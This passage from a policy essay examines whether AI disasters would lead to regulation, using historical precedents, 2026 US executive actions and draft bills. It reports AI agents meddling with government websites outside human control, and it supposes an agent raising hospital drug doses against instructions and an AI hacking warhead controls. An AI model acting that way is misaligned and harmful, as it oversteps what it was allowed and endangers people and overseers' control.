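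The point about blame fits the record well. The elixir deaths of 1937 led to a law, while the scattered deaths from other drugs did not. *The ‘Old AI’*, an essay on early electricity, describes a lineman who died in a tangle of overhead wires in Manhattan, above a lunchtime crowd that included influential aldermen. Similar deaths in less public places had less influence.

But the post's main example is the Three Mile Island accident, which it blames for making new reactors unaffordable, although reactor orders had collapsed before then. Several commenters also doubt the post's conclusion. One imagines that a nuclear warhead explodes in a city and experts disagree about whether an AI hacked the controls. A year later, the evidence points to an AI, but nobody knows which one and the disaster is no longer news. Another expects strong rules after a large disaster but not after a small one, and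 thinks small ones are more likely.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation could stall AI for decades while the rest of society carried on as usual. After 1978, the United States did not start and finish another nuclear plant until 2023, yet its economy kept growing. The essay's other examples include geoengineering, the genetic modification of people, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Most of the worldwide pauses in the essay lasted about 50 years.

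This shows that a long pause is possible, but not that one is likely. AI Impacts, which searched for technologies that people had held back, acknowledges that most technologies are not held back and that successful bans take a concerted effort. Nuclear power is also an imperfect precedent because weak demand caused much of its pause. Utilities that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas instead, but a company that gave up AI might have no good substitute, and its competitors might keep using AI.

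Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* starts from a dilemma that the British historian of science David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its dangers to write good rules. By the time people know enough, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist control. American farmers, for example, were already growing genetically modified soya on about half their soya land when StarLink caused a scare.

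Parson thinks the dilemma is less severe for some technologies. Reactors are few, competent organisations run them, and almost everyone agrees that they need strict controls. Most DNA research in the 1970s depended on public money, so the NIH could attach conditions to its grants. Frontier AI resembles reactors in that only a few companies train the most capable models, but those companies pay for their own research. Parson also lists AI among "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers activities with very different risks and a rule can easily cover too much or too little.

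Australia's minimum age for social media shows that a government can still pass a law late, but most of the teenagers covered by the law kept using the platforms. The dilemma is therefore better at predicting weak compliance than the absence of a law.

### Predictions and what would refute them

Unless AI causes a disaster, worry about it will probably keep producing state laws, disclosure rules and voluntary commitments instead of federal licensing. Alarm about recombinant DNA led to guidelines and town ordinances, and concern about social media has led to more state laws than federal ones.

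The White House's steps in 2026 mostly fit this pattern. In June, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that an order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. On 29 September the administration announced another order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised its preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

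In December the accord's six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Four days before the accord, news broke that OpenAI's systems had meddled with the websites of the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) says this happened without the company's knowledge, and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* describes heightened concern about AI agents acting outside human control. The news may have made the accord more urgent, but six companies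 probably did not negotiate all of it in those four days.

This prediction would fail if Congress required licences for frontier models before an AI system had killed people or done comparable damage. Congress set a precedent in 1954, when it required licences for commercial reactors before there had been any disaster at a commercial plant. However, the government had developed that technology itself and was opening it to private companies, so no existing industry stood to lose.

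After a disaster, Congress will probably pass a law based largely on an existing draft. The elixir deaths, thalidomide and Love Canal all helped pass laws that people had already begun writing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that were serious candidates in December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones.

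| Bill | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of other bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Almost any law would resemble one of them, so a useful prediction has to be more specific. The prediction here is that the law will give the Commerce Department power to block a model and will include an added clause or two about the accident itself, just as Congress added a clause on new drugs in 1938. A law built around something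 else, such as criminal penalties for developers, would refute this.

A law may also fail to address the harm that led to it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, gives steamboats as an example. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and reports listed about 150 people as killed or missing. Congress required inspections that year but did not define a safe boiler, and it required owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats.

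In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the steamboat *Henry Clay*, which had been racing another boat and carried two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Congress passed a stricter law 33 days later, almost 11 months before the trial of the boat's officers. The law set detailed standards for boilers and required licences for pilots and engineers, but it did not ban racing, and it left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871 and let inspectors limit the number of passengers.

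The note finds a similar weakness in California's vetoed SB 1047, because a model had to exceed both the bill's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its cost threshold of $100 million. Analysts projected that the price of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that price a developer could buy

100 ÷ 31 ≈ 3.2

times the computing threshold and still escape the bill. The most expensive models would have remained covered. An early version had also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the computing threshold, but legislators dropped that clause under political pressure.

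Rules written after an investigation tend to fit an accident's causes better, as most of the NRC's did after Three Mile Island. A law that Congress passes within a few months of an AI disaster should therefore fit the disaster's causes worse than rules an agency writes later. Comparing both with the findings of the official inquiry would test this prediction, and a close match between the early law and the findings would count against it.

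Courts and vetoes will probably decide whether alarm leads to lasting law. The Supreme Court struck down the core of the Communications Decency Act, and governors vetoed or weakened the strictest state AI bills. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any new federal law must survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Free-speech challenges threaten rules about what chatbots may say to teenagers more than rules about testing models for dangerous abilities.

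This prediction would be wrong if Congress overrode a veto to pass strict AI rules and the courts upheld them. It would be weaker, but not refuted, if President Trump signed such rules voluntarily. He might do so, since the MONITOR Act would, according to Hashim and colleagues, in effect formalise what his administration already does.

### A worked scenario

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an AI agent controlling drug pumps in several American hospitals raises the doses against its instructions and kills 60 patients. Investigators identify the company's model from the records and quickly rule out hackers and staff. This would meet any definition of a focusing event.

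If an AI model used in hospitals harmed patients, the company that made it would probably withdraw it within days. Regulators might also stop hospitals from using similar models, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused reactor licences after Three Mile Island. Congress would take longer to pass a statute.

| Event | Federal law | Time until the law |
|---|---|---|
| *Henry Clay* disaster, 1852 | Steamboat Act of 1852 | 33 days |
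| *Moselle* explosion, 1838 | Steamboat Act of 1838 | 73 days |
| *Washington Post* story on thalidomide, 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments | 87 days |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | About 8 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | About 17 months |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | Federal Aviation Act | About 26 months |
| *Sultana* explosion, 1865 | Steamboat Act of 1871 | Almost 6 years |
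| Recombinant DNA alarm, 1970s | None | No law |

The two drug laws are the closest matches, because in both cases people could trace the harm to a particular product and Congress already had a bill. If the same intervals held for AI, the president would sign a law between 27 May and about 1 November 2027.

That range is much less reliable than it looks. Suppose the next interval comes from the same distribution as the past ones. If there are *n* past intervals, the new one is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when someone ranks them all by length. Two of those places are outside the old range, so the chance of landing inside it is

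(*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The chance is one in three with only the two drug laws and 75 per cent with all seven laws in the table, but the range for all seven runs from early April 2027 to early 2033.

Even the 75 per cent figure is based on the assumption that a law follows every such disaster. If a third of them led to no law, the chance would fall to 50 per cent. Nobody knows the real share, because historians mostly collect disasters that did lead to laws. The recombinant DNA alarm is little help in estimating it, since nobody had died.

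The intervals also depend on the starting date. The thalidomide interval is almost 11 months instead of 87 days if counted from Widukind Lenz's warning in Germany in November 1961. The past cases also come from different centuries and different Congresses. They support a rough guess that a federal law would follow the hospital deaths within three months to two years, with a substantial chance that none would follow.

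Trump might veto the first bill, though a scare can change a president's mind, as it did Kennedy's. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could halt a model almost at once in an emergency, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the president signed it. If Trump signed it on 1 November 2027, they would start in May 2029.

The law would probably include a clause on AI in medical equipment, attached to a general system for evaluating frontier models. But it might not address the cause of the deaths. If the hospitals had tried to save money by letting the agent change doses without a nurse's approval, testing the model before release might not have prevented them.

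### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

Every interval in the table begins with a disaster that left Congress able to respond, but some people fear an AI disaster that would not. According to the forum post, a misaligned AI able to kill on a huge scale is unlikely to stop there, though the post expresses sympathy for those who hope for a failure that leaves humanity "a second chance". Brookings's recommendation to focus on effects works only if humanity can survive the first bad ones.

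Parson makes a similar point about pollution, that regulation which lags behind an industry and then catches up succeeds only if nature does not collapse suddenly in the meantime. For very large and uncertain risks, he suggests controls stricter than current knowledge clearly justifies, with a way to loosen or tighten them later. The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA worked much like this. But people who are not yet persuaded of the danger have little reason to accept such rules, and they are harder to persuade without a disaster.

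A smaller accident could help, but it could also prompt a misguided response. One reply to the forum post warns that Congress might pass rules that unintentionally outlaw promising safety methods and encourage dangerous ones. Another describes an accident that slows the leading projects until others take over in secret or abroad.

AI is also unusual because its developers voice the fear themselves, whereas the makers of the elixir and thalidomide did not warn about their products. According to Hashim and colleagues, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in December 2026 for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

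The nearest precedent is recombinant DNA, where scientists warned of the risks and some of them later lobbied against the toughest bills. AI companies' warnings may likewise draw attention to the subject while the companies press for mild rules. Brockman had already backed a political fund that opposed the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. A company's general support for regulation therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to a particular bill.

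Competition between states makes strict rules harder to adopt and keep. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in the history of nuclear technology. Some describe a period from 1944 to 1951 when governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed extreme. One was the American Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. Even after the shock of the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one of the works, it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

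AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it has so many ordinary uses and is difficult to detect. But AI Impacts points out that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so fewer companies would have to cooperate.

Hatz describes a model of a race in which spending more on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This risk is especially high when the competitors are closely matched.

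Rivalry between countries should also limit how widely an AI accident leads to new restrictions. After Fukushima, Germany closed its reactors while South Korea kept building them, and neither had to worry that the other's choice would put it at a military disadvantage. A government deciding whether to restrict AI after a disaster would have to consider whether its rivals would do the same.
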